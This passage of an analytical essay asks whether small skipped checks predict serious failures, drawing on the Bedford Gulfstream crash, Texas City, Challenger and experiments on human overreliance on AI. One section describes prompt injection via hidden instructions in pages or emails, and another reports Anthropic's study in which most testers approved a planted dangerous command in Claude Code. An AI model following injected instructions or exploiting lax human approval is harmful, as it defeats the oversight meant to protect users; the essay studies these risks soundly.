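Rasmussen's account is less favorable to the claim that small deviations predict accidents. He argued that people never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident an investigator can find somebody who deviated from a procedure. If every team drifts, a deviation doesn't distinguish the team that will have an accident from the others. It would be better to measure how close each team has come to the limit. Seeded errors could roughly show this at the consulting firm, because they test whether the remaining checks still catch mistakes.

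### The crash at Bedford

On May 31, 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the flight controls locked. The jet ran off the end of the runway, went through the airport fence and stopped across a ravine, where it burned. All seven people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

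A gust lock holds a parked jet's control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them. The crew should release it before starting the engines. Afterward, a pilot should move the controls as far as they will go in each direction to confirm that they are free. This crew did neither. The cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the jet reaching the runway.

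The jet had another safeguard, a mechanical link that Gulfstream intended to keep the throttles almost closed while the lock was on by limiting the levers to about 6 degrees of movement. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers moved 18 to 24 degrees. The pilot in command felt the throttles stop short, switched on the automatic throttle, which moved them a little further, and continued the takeoff. When he tried to lift the nose, the controls would not move. He said the lock was on, and repeated it six times in the next 13 seconds.

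The crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of his first remark. One of them apparently tried to free the controls by cutting off hydraulic pressure. Some G-IV pilots did this to release a stuck lock on the ground, but it was unlikely to work at that speed. They began to brake after ten seconds and reduced engine power four seconds later. The NTSB concluded that the impact was survivable but that the fire spread too quickly for anyone to escape.

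A data recorder held 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots over nine months, including the accident takeoff. They had made a complete control check before two of them and a partial check before 16. Excluding the accident, they had skipped all or part of the check before 173 of 175 takeoffs, or 98.9% (the NTSB gives 98%).

At least one of the pilots had once been more careful. A contract pilot who flew with the pilot in command a few times several years earlier recalled that he checked the controls before every flight, though without reading from a checklist. The NTSB thinks the crew probably experienced "procedural drift", a growing gap between written rules and actual practice. People who repeat a check for years and never find anything wrong come to think it is unimportant. Pilots at a large airline often fly with someone new and have to follow standard procedures, but these two flew almost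 exclusively with each other, so they could gradually abandon those procedures together.

Nobody else was likely to notice. Their employer had one aircraft and did not monitor its flight data, and the more senior of the two pilots was responsible for making sure crews followed procedures. The operation passed external safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the second auditor did not observe a flight because none took place during the audit.

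Bedford does not fit the order claim well, though it is often a persuasive example of small lapses that lead to disaster. The control check was a low-scrutiny task, but the stakes were never low because it protected the crew's own lives. On all 175 earlier takeoffs the elevators moved freely as the jet gained speed, so a check would not have found the gust lock engaged. Even after a record like that, the formula in the previous section gives a 1 in 177 chance of a problem on the next takeoff, and no pilot would knowingly accept such a risk to save a minute. The crew were already skipping this check when the recording began, so it is unknown whether they had dropped less important ones earlier.

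The crash is also poor evidence of carry-over, because the pilots skipped the same check every day, including the day it mattered. A closer parallel would be a lawyer who never verifies AI-generated citations and eventually files an invented one, rather than the consultant who moves from unread summaries to an unread client analysis. The pilots' habits may have spread in one respect, since they seem to have stopped using checklists in general and so had to rely on memory to release the lock.

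### How other crews compare

To show that the skipped checks predict accidents, researchers would need to record how often each crew skipped them, across many crews, and then follow those crews for several years. If the crews that skipped the most checks went on to have more accidents per flight, skipping checks would be a leading indicator. Fatal crashes are so rare that researchers would probably also have to count lesser failures, such as attempts to take off with the controls wrongly set.

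The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), an industry group, produced *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) at the NTSB's request. The report covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015.

| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew, 175 earlier takeoffs | Flights in the NBAA's data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.1% | 82.3% |
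| Partial | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| None | 89.7% | 2.0% |

These figures suggest that the crew was an outlier, at least compared with crews at operators that monitor their flights, although the NTSB had suggested it might not be. According to the NBAA, only about 1% of business operators had a monitoring program, and those that did may have been more careful than the rest. The NBAA also counted flights rather than crews, so the 2% of flights with no check could come from a few crews that never made one or from many that occasionally forgot. Evaluating the prediction claim requires distinguishing between these two possibilities.

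The NBAA did not link the skipped checks to later accidents, so the comparison can't be taken further. But its figures show that a manager could learn little from a single lapse. Crews skipped all or part of the check on 25,381 flights. Even if one of those flights had ended like the one at Bedford, a manager who treated every lapse as a warning would have raised 25,380 false alarms. A crew's rate of skipped checks over many flights is more useful. A rate of 98.9% deserves attention when the average is about 18%, even if no one has shown that it predicts a crash.

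The accident had little lasting effect on other crews. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after it, although an unusually high figure in January 2013 raised the earlier average. By the end of 2015 the share was back to about 2%. The overall rate of incomplete or missing checks hardly changed after the NTSB's final report, going from 17.66% before it to 17.58% in the following three months.

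### Heinrich's ratio and the Texas City explosion

Many safety managers believe that small failures predict large ones because of a ratio in Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Managers often draw this as a triangle, with major injuries at the top, and conclude that they can reduce major injuries by reducing the accidents at the base.

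The evidence for Heinrich's numbers is weak. He relied on insurance claims and employers' records that later researchers have been unable to examine, as the safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Accidents that injure nobody also tend to leave no record, so it is hard to see how he could have counted 300 of them for every major injury.

Even an accurate ratio would support the conclusion only for accidents of the same kind. A worker who slips on an oily floor usually gets up unhurt, sometimes has a bruise and very occasionally breaks a hip. The difference is luck, so cleaning the floor should lead to fewer broken hips as well as fewer slips, but it won't prevent a boiler explosion.

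BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the standard example. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while an instrument gave a false reading of the level. The liquid overflowed through a vent, and the vapor ignited and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had taken the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. That rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar injuries, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow.

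The refinery did have relevant warnings. During most startups of the same tower in the previous five years, liquid level or pressure had risen abnormally high, and managers had not investigated these events as near misses. Texas City is a good argument against using minor injuries to predict explosions, but small deviations in a process may still warn of a large failure in that process.

An employer deciding what to monitor in AI use also has to consider which kinds of small lapses share causes with serious ones. Not reading an AI-written summary and not reading an AI-written market analysis could share a cause, such as too much trust in the tool. Even frequent typing errors in AI-written emails probably have little in common with an invented citation in a court brief.

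### Hindsight and the missing count

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once we know that it happened. The O-ring history in the table above looks like a steady progression toward disaster partly because the table leaves out everything else, including the many other faults that NASA's engineers dealt with on every mission. After the first damage to a joint between booster segments in 1981, NASA flew seven more missions without finding any more in that type of joint, although it lost one mission's boosters at sea. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent.

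The usual remedy is to count the deviations that led to nothing. This often makes a warning look weaker, as with the skipped control checks, but it would have made the Challenger warning look stronger. The night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol discussed whether cold weather made O-ring damage more likely. They compared only the flights with damage, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above but on all four at 63°F or below, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

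The leak test had changed as well as the temperature. Early in 1984 NASA began testing the joints between segments at a higher air pressure. The air blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings, so a safety check was causing damage. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did 11 of the warmer ones, and the Commission's flight-by-flight record shows damage to these joints on only two of those 11. The higher pressure therefore can't explain the whole difference. Still, four flights are very few. If cold damaged the rings only half the time, all four cold flights would show damage by chance once in 16.

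NASA already had records of the flights without damage, so including them required no new experiment. An employer that investigates only the AI errors that reached clients is in a similar position to the managers that night. It could learn more by also reviewing how staff handled a sample of work that turned out fine.

### Tests against later accidents

Some of the aviation evidence comes closer to testing the prediction claim. The NTSB cites its earlier study of major accidents involving crew error between 1978 and 1990, in which a checklist that the crew had not started or had performed badly helped to cause six of the ten takeoff accidents. Judging whether such lapses predict accidents requires a comparison with ordinary flights. Observers on more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013 saw at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of them. The two figures measure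 different things, since many of those departures had nothing to do with checklists. But when departures are this common, finding one before a crash is not surprising.

According to the NTSB, industry data also indicate that such departures make later crew errors substantially more likely. This is the closest its report comes to directly supporting the prediction claim, but the report doesn't give the size of the effect. The data also concern later errors, which other safeguards usually catch, rather than accidents. And being in a hurry might cause a crew both to skip a procedure and to make a later mistake, even if skipping the procedure didn't cause the mistake.

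In *A Study of the Lagged Relationships Among Safety Climate, Safety Motivation, Safety Behavior, and Accidents*, Neal and Griffin (2006) asked hospital staff about their safety behavior twice and linked their answers to five years of accident records. Work groups whose behavior improved had fewer accidents afterward. This fits the claim that everyday behavior can predict accidents, because the change in behavior came first and the study included groups that had no serious accident. But the staff reported their own behavior, and most of the accidents were ordinary workplace accidents.

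Companies often use safety climate, the staff's shared impression of how seriously their employer takes safety, as a leading indicator. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), which pools many earlier studies, found that past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted future injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt may rate their employer poorly, which would make a climate survey partly a lagging indicator. The same could happen with AI if staff start checking its summaries again after an embarrassing mistake. The rate of checking would then reflect that mistake as well as the risk of another.

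### Vaughan's idea applied to AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes and discusses an essay by security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the normalization of deviance to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable when it is not, and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They take the absence of a successful attack as proof that their systems are secure.

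His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI model follows them as if they came from its user. The comparison with Challenger works well here, because a company can learn little from a thousand harmless emails about what its AI will do with a malicious one, just as NASA could learn little from warm-weather launches about launching in the cold. The comparison works less well for ordinary mistakes. If the consulting firm's tool has summarized nine meetings correctly and someone has read those summaries, the firm has real evidence about how the tool will handle the tenth.

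NASA's engineers recovered the boosters after almost every flight and measured the damage, so they knew that the joint was not working as designed, even though they misjudged what they saw. The office case is worse because an employee who files summaries unopened never sees the errors, which can accumulate without anyone having to justify ignoring them.

Vaughan's theory is about organizations, and Rehberger also writes about companies and their AI vendors. Their work suggests that a whole firm's idea of a proper check may shift, and comparing employees with one another would miss that change. It gives little reason to think that a person who leaves summaries unread will later leave a client analysis unread.

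Vaughan began her research knowing that an accident had happened. Rehberger doesn't know whether one will, so hindsight cannot have shaped his choice of example, but he also has no accident to explain. When Willison linked to the essay, he worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm in a case that made headlines. A company that has seen no such harm may be drifting toward an accident, or it may be right that its safeguards are good enough.

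Dropping a human approval step may also be a sensible response to a better product, and the company's reasons would help distinguish this from drift. The company had evidence for the change if it tested the new version on difficult and malicious inputs before removing the step. If it removed the step because six months had passed without a complaint, it was reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings.

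## Experiments on stakes, repetition and checking

People will stop checking small tasks first if they take more care when more is at stake and grow less careful as routine work keeps going well. Accident investigators can't easily test either assumption, because they can't rerun a flight with different stakes. Experimenters can test the first by paying some volunteers more for correct answers, and the second by planting a mistake early in the session for some and late for others.

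### Higher stakes in an invented diagnosis

In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), volunteers diagnosed an invented bone disease in "Blockies", computer-generated creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if its image showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Each volunteer judged 40 images alone, then judged them again in a different order with an AI's recommendation for each. The AI was wrong about 12 of the 40.

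Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and promised a bonus of £1.50, with deductions if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and stood to earn £4.50, with deductions below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

Before collecting the data, Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people slower, more accurate, less trusting of the AI and less prone to overreliance. When they had the AI's help, the higher-stakes group spent longer on each image. But they were not significantly more accurate, trusted the AI about as much, and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses.

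Under the earlier checking rule, a larger possible loss (L) makes a check more worthwhile, and these participants did put in more effort when they had more to lose. But effort prevents a loss only if the check finds the error, which depends on d. Johnson suggests that the images were so hard that people doubted their own judgment and deferred to the AI under pressure. The consulting firm employee could likewise spend an hour on the market analysis, far longer than on any meeting summary, and still send the client the wrong figure.

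The evidence for this is thin. The study had 52 participants, 24 with low stakes and 28 with higher stakes, and the difference in overreliance only just reached statistical significance. If the true effect is as large as the one Johnson measured, a study of this size would detect it only about half the time. The measure also counts a wrong diagnosis as overreliance if the AI made the same mistake, even when the participant would have made it alone. Johnson therefore looked separately at images that a participant first diagnosed correctly but the AI got wrong. The median participant kept the correct answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with higher stakes, a difference that just missed significance.

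It is also unclear how different the stakes felt. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer in both groups was five out of five.

In the low-stakes group, participants were more likely to stick with a correct first diagnosis when they took longer over the image. In the higher-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference. Johnson concludes that under higher stakes people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

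### Money and wrong advice

In much larger experiments, higher stakes made people more careful with AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following it would not count as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, each with 812 to 853 people, some participants gained 10 cents for every correct answer, lost 10 cents for every wrong one and got nothing for declining.

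People asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake. In one experiment, the average number of requests across six questions fell from 5.44 to 4.93. In another, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, it fell from 5.27 to 4.53. People with access to the AI also answered more questions correctly when money was at stake. Their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% in one of these experiments, from 11% to 16% in the other, and from 7% to 14% in a third, where the advice appeared automatically. The researchers had not planned these accuracy comparisons, but the result was similar in all three experiments.

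Even with this improvement, people who had the AI did much worse than people who didn't. Among participants with money at stake in the experiment with reminders, those without the AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and declined 41%, while those with it answered 16% correctly and declined 8%. Under the payment rule, those averages come to a loss of about 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

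Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a larger effect with reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They secretly controlled whether an optional AI chatbot gave correct or wrong answers. About half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, which appropriate reliance requires.

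But Shaw and Nave always gave the rewards and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one helped. The distinction matters at the consulting firm, where an employee has good reason to care about a client's analysis but may not learn for months whether it was right.

### Why the results differ

| | Johnson | Marcoccia and colleagues | Shaw and Nave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 | 812, 843 and 853 | 450 |
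| Task | Diagnosing images | Recalling details of films | Solving reasoning puzzles |
| What raised the stakes | A larger bonus for the whole task and a more serious disease | 10 cents won or lost on each answer | 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, with feedback |
| Quality of the AI's advice | Right 70% of the time | Almost always wrong | Right on some puzzles and wrong on others, by design |
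| Response to wrong advice when stakes were higher | People accepted more of it | People sought less advice and answered more accurately | People rejected it about twice as often |

The simplest explanation is that Johnson's sample was small, so the finding could be due to chance. A larger study might find that stakes have no effect on overreliance, or the opposite effect.

If the finding is real, the difference may depend on whether people could check the answer. People who doubt the chatbot's solution to a puzzle can work through the puzzle themselves, so a reward for accuracy encourages them to do something that helps. But looking longer at an ambiguous image may only make people less sure of what they saw.

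The film questions don't fully fit this explanation, since thinking harder won't tell someone the color of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. But people without the AI got more than a quarter of the answers right, so some participants evidently knew or could guess them. Those participants could do better simply by not using the AI. Some may also have looked up answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

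Ignoring the AI was a good policy for the film questions because its advice was almost worthless. Johnson's AI was right 70% of the time, so a participant who ignored it would have missed a lot of good advice. The tools people use at work are usually closer to Johnson's AI, and often more accurate. If higher stakes simply make people suspicious of AI, they will catch more errors but also redo work that was fine.

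*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered by researchers at Clemson University, may help separate these explanations. It tests how penalties for wrong answers affect people's reliance on an AI's recommendations when they count objects in pictures, a task where anyone can check the answer by counting again. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in September 2026.

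People who can check an AI's answers do not always check them well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance persisted. Participants who trusted the chatbot highly were eager to question it further but not to consult outside sources, so they were relying on the chatbot to verify its own answers. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when its information was wrong. If the employee asks her AI tool whether it is sure about the client's market figures and it says yes, a log might count this as a check, even though it had little chance of finding the error.

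The results on stakes mildly support the order claim. People spent longer, or relied on the AI less, when they had more to lose, which is what we would expect if checks lapse first where errors matter least. But each experiment compared different people at different stakes, so none shows one person's checks lapsing on small tasks and then on large ones. The sums were also tiny compared with the cost of a bad client analysis, and Raees and Papangelis found that 45% of the experiments they reviewed did not use tasks relevant to the participants' expertise.

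### Twenty minutes of steady automation

Psychologists were studying how repetition dulls attention long before AI could write summaries. The standard demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice.

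The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. The changes in reliability apparently gave the others a reason to keep watching.

The researchers found no such problem when monitoring was the participants' only job. Participants then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Repetition therefore caused the problem only when people had other things to do, as they do in most office work. This also fits the argument that people put the attention they save on small checks to good use, because the participants still had an aircraft to steer. A sensible person might watch a steady system less and fly more carefully. The experiment shows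 what that person would miss, but not whether the more careful flying would make up for it.

People can also miss errors they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, much as screeners search luggage for weapons. People missed the target more often when it rarely appeared. An AI tool's mistakes also become rarer as it improves, so the employee could read every summary as the rules require and still become more likely to overlook a wrong date when one appears.

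Both experiments concern vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events. They are less informative about decisions, such as whether to open a document. A request that a person must approve or refuse is a closer match for such decisions.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code is a programming tool that lets an AI model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode it asks for permission first, and users approve almost every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people read these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed,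 so approving the request did no harm.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Both habit and calculation would predict this decline. A tester who has clicked "approve" 50 times may click it again before reading the request. Alternatively, the earlier formula puts the chance of trouble on the next request at 1 in 52 after 50 harmless ones, so a tester with nothing of her own at risk has little reason to read it.

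The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 180 would have caught it instead of 143, and about 870 would still have missed it instead of 910. Most testers were evidently not reading closely from the start. They may have brought that habit from their own work, or never cared much about an unfamiliar project.

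Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor decided when the command would appear. Even if the timing was random, only sessions with many requests could contain a late command, and the testers in those sessions may have been approving requests quickly from the start. Showing that individuals become less careful would have required several dangerous commands in each session, though a tester who spotted one would probably have been on guard for the rest.

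The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so their real stakes were low. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, and less carefully when nobody is evaluating them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an automated alternative to human approval. It tested that alternative in the same study and published the figures to explain why it was making it the default. The count of 143 refusals is simple enough to accept as reported, but an independent comparison of human reviewers would be more persuasive.

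This test resembles the step from meeting summaries to a client analysis in one respect. Most of the requests were for routine commands, but the planted one would have been serious on a real machine. The same person approved both kinds with the same button, as in the experiment by Vance and colleagues with harmless notices and a location request. However, the danger existed only in the text, so a tester who understood that the environment was artificial could have approved the command without being careless about anything she valued.

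### From low stakes to high stakes in the same people

No experiment seems to have followed the same people from low-stakes to high-stakes AI tasks and measured how carefully they checked each. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle plausible but false AI answers and found no study that compared higher-risk with lower-risk content in a single design. Studies of medical advice, for instance, used only medical questions. Nearly all the studies recorded whether people relied on a wrong answer, but few directly measured whether they had doubted it or tried to check it. Combining the existing studies therefore can't make up for the missing experiment.

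The closest work on repeated behavior measures how often people turn to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 592 people, in which some had to complete two tasks with an AI chatbot and others had to complete them alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a synonym for "enjoy", and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had used it for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

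Another group first answered a personality questionnaire instead of doing tasks. Its members used the chatbot about as often as the people who had worked alone. This suggests that using AI encouraged people to use it more, and that working alone did not discourage them from using it.

The added use was inefficient, since people who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer than those who did the task themselves. In a related experiment, participants expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake, and participants who had just used it were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone.

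Two tasks were enough to produce some carry-over, but not the kind that would support the prediction claim. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent the chatbot at least one message as using AI, including people who only wanted to confirm their own answer, so some of the added "use" was checking. The later tasks were always easy and had no stakes. The effect appeared whether the first two tasks were easy or difficult, so nothing suggests that small tasks are especially likely to start the habit. The researchers also measured the effect within minutes, and someone who already has the chatbot open may keep using it for a while out of inertia and return to normal the next day.

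The experiment by Biswas and colleagues on grammar, travel and image questions gives more direct evidence on trust, because it followed the same people through different tasks. It also helps show whether trust carries over between tasks or some people simply trust AI more in general. Across all participants, people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher after one task gave an estimate 4.3 points higher, on average, at the start of the next. This fell to 3 points when the researchers allowed for some people giving higher estimates on every task, so differences between people explain part of the link, but most of it remained.

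Participants in that experiment chose whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, so they had no output to check. They also found out about any error, because they learned the correct answer every time. The employee in the consulting case, by contrast, has a document she can read and gets no feedback if she doesn't read it.

People rely less on an AI when they notice its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people worked on diagrams with an AI that made mistakes 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors they saw, the less they used it. The researchers expected mistakes on easy diagrams to reduce use more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no significant difference. If this holds for office work, mistakes in meeting summaries could make the employee more cautious with the tool, as long as she reads the summaries and notices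 the mistakes.

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh and colleagues tested whether cheating escalates by giving people chances to cheat for money over several rounds. Participants were more likely to cheat for a large reward if the temptation had grown gradually than if it had appeared suddenly. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their behavior is acceptable. Encouraging participants to focus on avoiding mistakes weakened the effect.

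These experiments are relevant because the same people moved from small lapses to larger ones. The finding also suggests that the size of each step matters. An employee who skips reading meeting summaries, then a contract summary, and then a market analysis never has to make a big decision. But the participants were not using AI, and cheating differs from skipping a check. A cheater needs an excuse because she knows she is breaking a rule for her own gain, whereas an employee who stops reading accurate summaries may think, correctly, that she is using her time well. The experiments also increased the reward for cheating, while in the consulting case it is the risk to somebody else that grows.

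The randomized comparison suggested earlier, in which some employees must read their summaries and others can choose whether to, could be extended into a direct test of high-stakes checking. After several months, researchers would place one known error in each person's high-stakes work and compare how many people in each group missed it. They would need to intercept each document before it reached a client.

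Such a test would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% of one group missed the error and 40% of the other did. Anthropic's study had more participants than that, but it needed each of them for only one session.

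## What workers say they check

Unlike the experiments, surveys and interviews can cover months of real work, though only as people remember and describe it.

### Unchecked output in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, reports how often employees in 47 countries said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. The survey reached more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Among those who used AI, 34% said never, 24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes. The headline figure of 66% combines the last two groups, so it includes people who did it once or twice.

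On another question, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% usually verify AI output but have also relied on some without evaluating it. The consulting employee would have been one of them in the spring, when she read her market analyses but not her summaries. But neither question mentioned how serious an error would be, so the figures can't show whether people skip checks mainly on low-stakes tasks.

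Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI, which included putting in less effort and making mistakes because of AI. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits Rasmussen's account of people saving effort under pressure, though having to fix AI mistakes could also cause strain.

The researchers had run a similar survey in 17 of the countries in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By 2024, many more employees used AI at work, but their average trust in it had fallen, meaningfully so in 10 of the 17 countries. The researchers suggest that people had run into errors and adjusted their expectations. If so, using AI does not always make people trust it more. But the survey compared national averages, which can't show whether individual employees became more careful.

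### 936 examples from 319 workers

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three real examples of using it, if possible one each of creating something, finding or handling information, and getting advice. They kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking and explained why or why not.

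Participants reported some critical thinking in 555 (59%) of the examples. They probably checked the output in a smaller share, because critical thinking could also mean setting a clear goal or rewording a prompt. In their written answers, 114 participants described comparing the AI's information with other sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking references the AI cited. The other 41% of examples were not all shortcuts, since many may have involved no rule or earlier practice that called for a check.

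Participants also rated, from one to five, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how these ratings related to critical thinking, holding the other factors constant. The coefficients are changes in log odds, which are hard to picture, so the last column below applies each one to a person who starts with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking.

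| Increase in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, by one point | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Confidence in oneself, by one point | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output, by one point | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |
| General tendency to reflect on one's work, by one standard deviation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 72% |
| General trust in generative AI, by one standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 | 60% |

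Among the task ratings, confidence in the AI had the clearest link to critical thinking. General trust in generative AI had almost no link once the statistical model included confidence in the AI for the specific task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the task ratings may already capture what general trust would have explained. If people decide task by task, the fact that an employee leaves AI summaries unread is weak evidence of how she will treat an AI market analysis, unless her confidence in the AI carries over between the two tasks.

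The result for reflection gives the prediction claim more support. People who generally reflect on their work reported more critical thinking across their examples, so someone who skips critical thinking on one task may be somewhat more likely to skip it on another. However, both measures are self-reports, and people who like to see themselves as thoughtful may exaggerate both.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the regression can't show what causes what. Confidence in the AI may lead people to think less critically, but people who examine its output closely may also find mistakes and lose confidence.

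### Reasons for not checking

Participants who had not thought critically gave reasons that match the terms of the checking rule closely, though none of them had seen it.

| Reason | Participants, out of 319 | Term in the checking rule |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 | An error seems unlikely (low p) |
| They could not easily judge the output, for example because they did not know the subject | 58 | A check is expensive or would miss the error (high c, low d) |
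| The task seemed trivial | 55 | An error would cost little (low L) |
| They had no time | 44 | A check is expensive (high c) |
| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 | An error would cost little (low L) |
| Checking was not part of their job | 11 | Someone else would catch the error (high r) |

Researchers counted these reasons from free-text answers, in which participants could give several. The counts may understate how many people shared each reason, because they include only those who thought to mention it.

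More participants said they skipped checks because they trusted the AI than because the task was trivial. The reason affects what a manager can infer from a skipped check. Someone who doesn't check a social media post because it is trivial has no such reason to skip checking a legal letter, but someone who believes that AI output is always truthful, as one participant did, has the same reason in both cases. Many of those who cited trust were in between, since they trusted the AI only with simple tasks.

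The 58 who had trouble judging the output are a problem for the claim that checks fail first on low-stakes tasks. Some participants accepted what the AI wrote because they doubted their own ability, and one gave the example of composing legal letters, which is not a low-stakes task. For these people, checks may fail on difficult, important work while they still proofread their emails.

In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. A pharmacist, for example, double-checked her professional development records because a mistake might get her suspended. These answers are the survey's best support for the claim that people take shortcuts on low-stakes work first, but they are people's own explanations of their behavior. The survey did not ask participants to rate the stakes of each task, so the regression can't show whether they thought more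 critically when the stakes were higher.

The survey supports only the starting point of Lee and colleagues' warning about lost practice, which is that some workers save critical thinking for important tasks. The researchers questioned each participant once and did not measure anyone's skill, so they could not have detected a decline. They recommend studies that follow people over time.

### Handing over harder work

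In its August 2025 study of its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic came closer to tracing how trust develops. Besides work that was low-stakes or easy to check, employees gave Claude work that bored them. One said the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. On average, staff estimated that they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

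Boredom is a worse reason than low stakes to hand a task to AI, because plenty of boring work matters, such as verifying citations. People who delegate whatever bores them will also be tempted to skip checking the result, since that is usually boring too.

Many interviewees gave Claude harder tasks over time. One began with basic questions about a programming language and later used Claude Code for all their coding. Most kept high-level design for themselves, but many called this boundary a "moving target" that they adjusted as the models improved. These accounts are broadly consistent with Anthropic's usage records, which show harder tasks and fewer human instructions per task over the previous six months.

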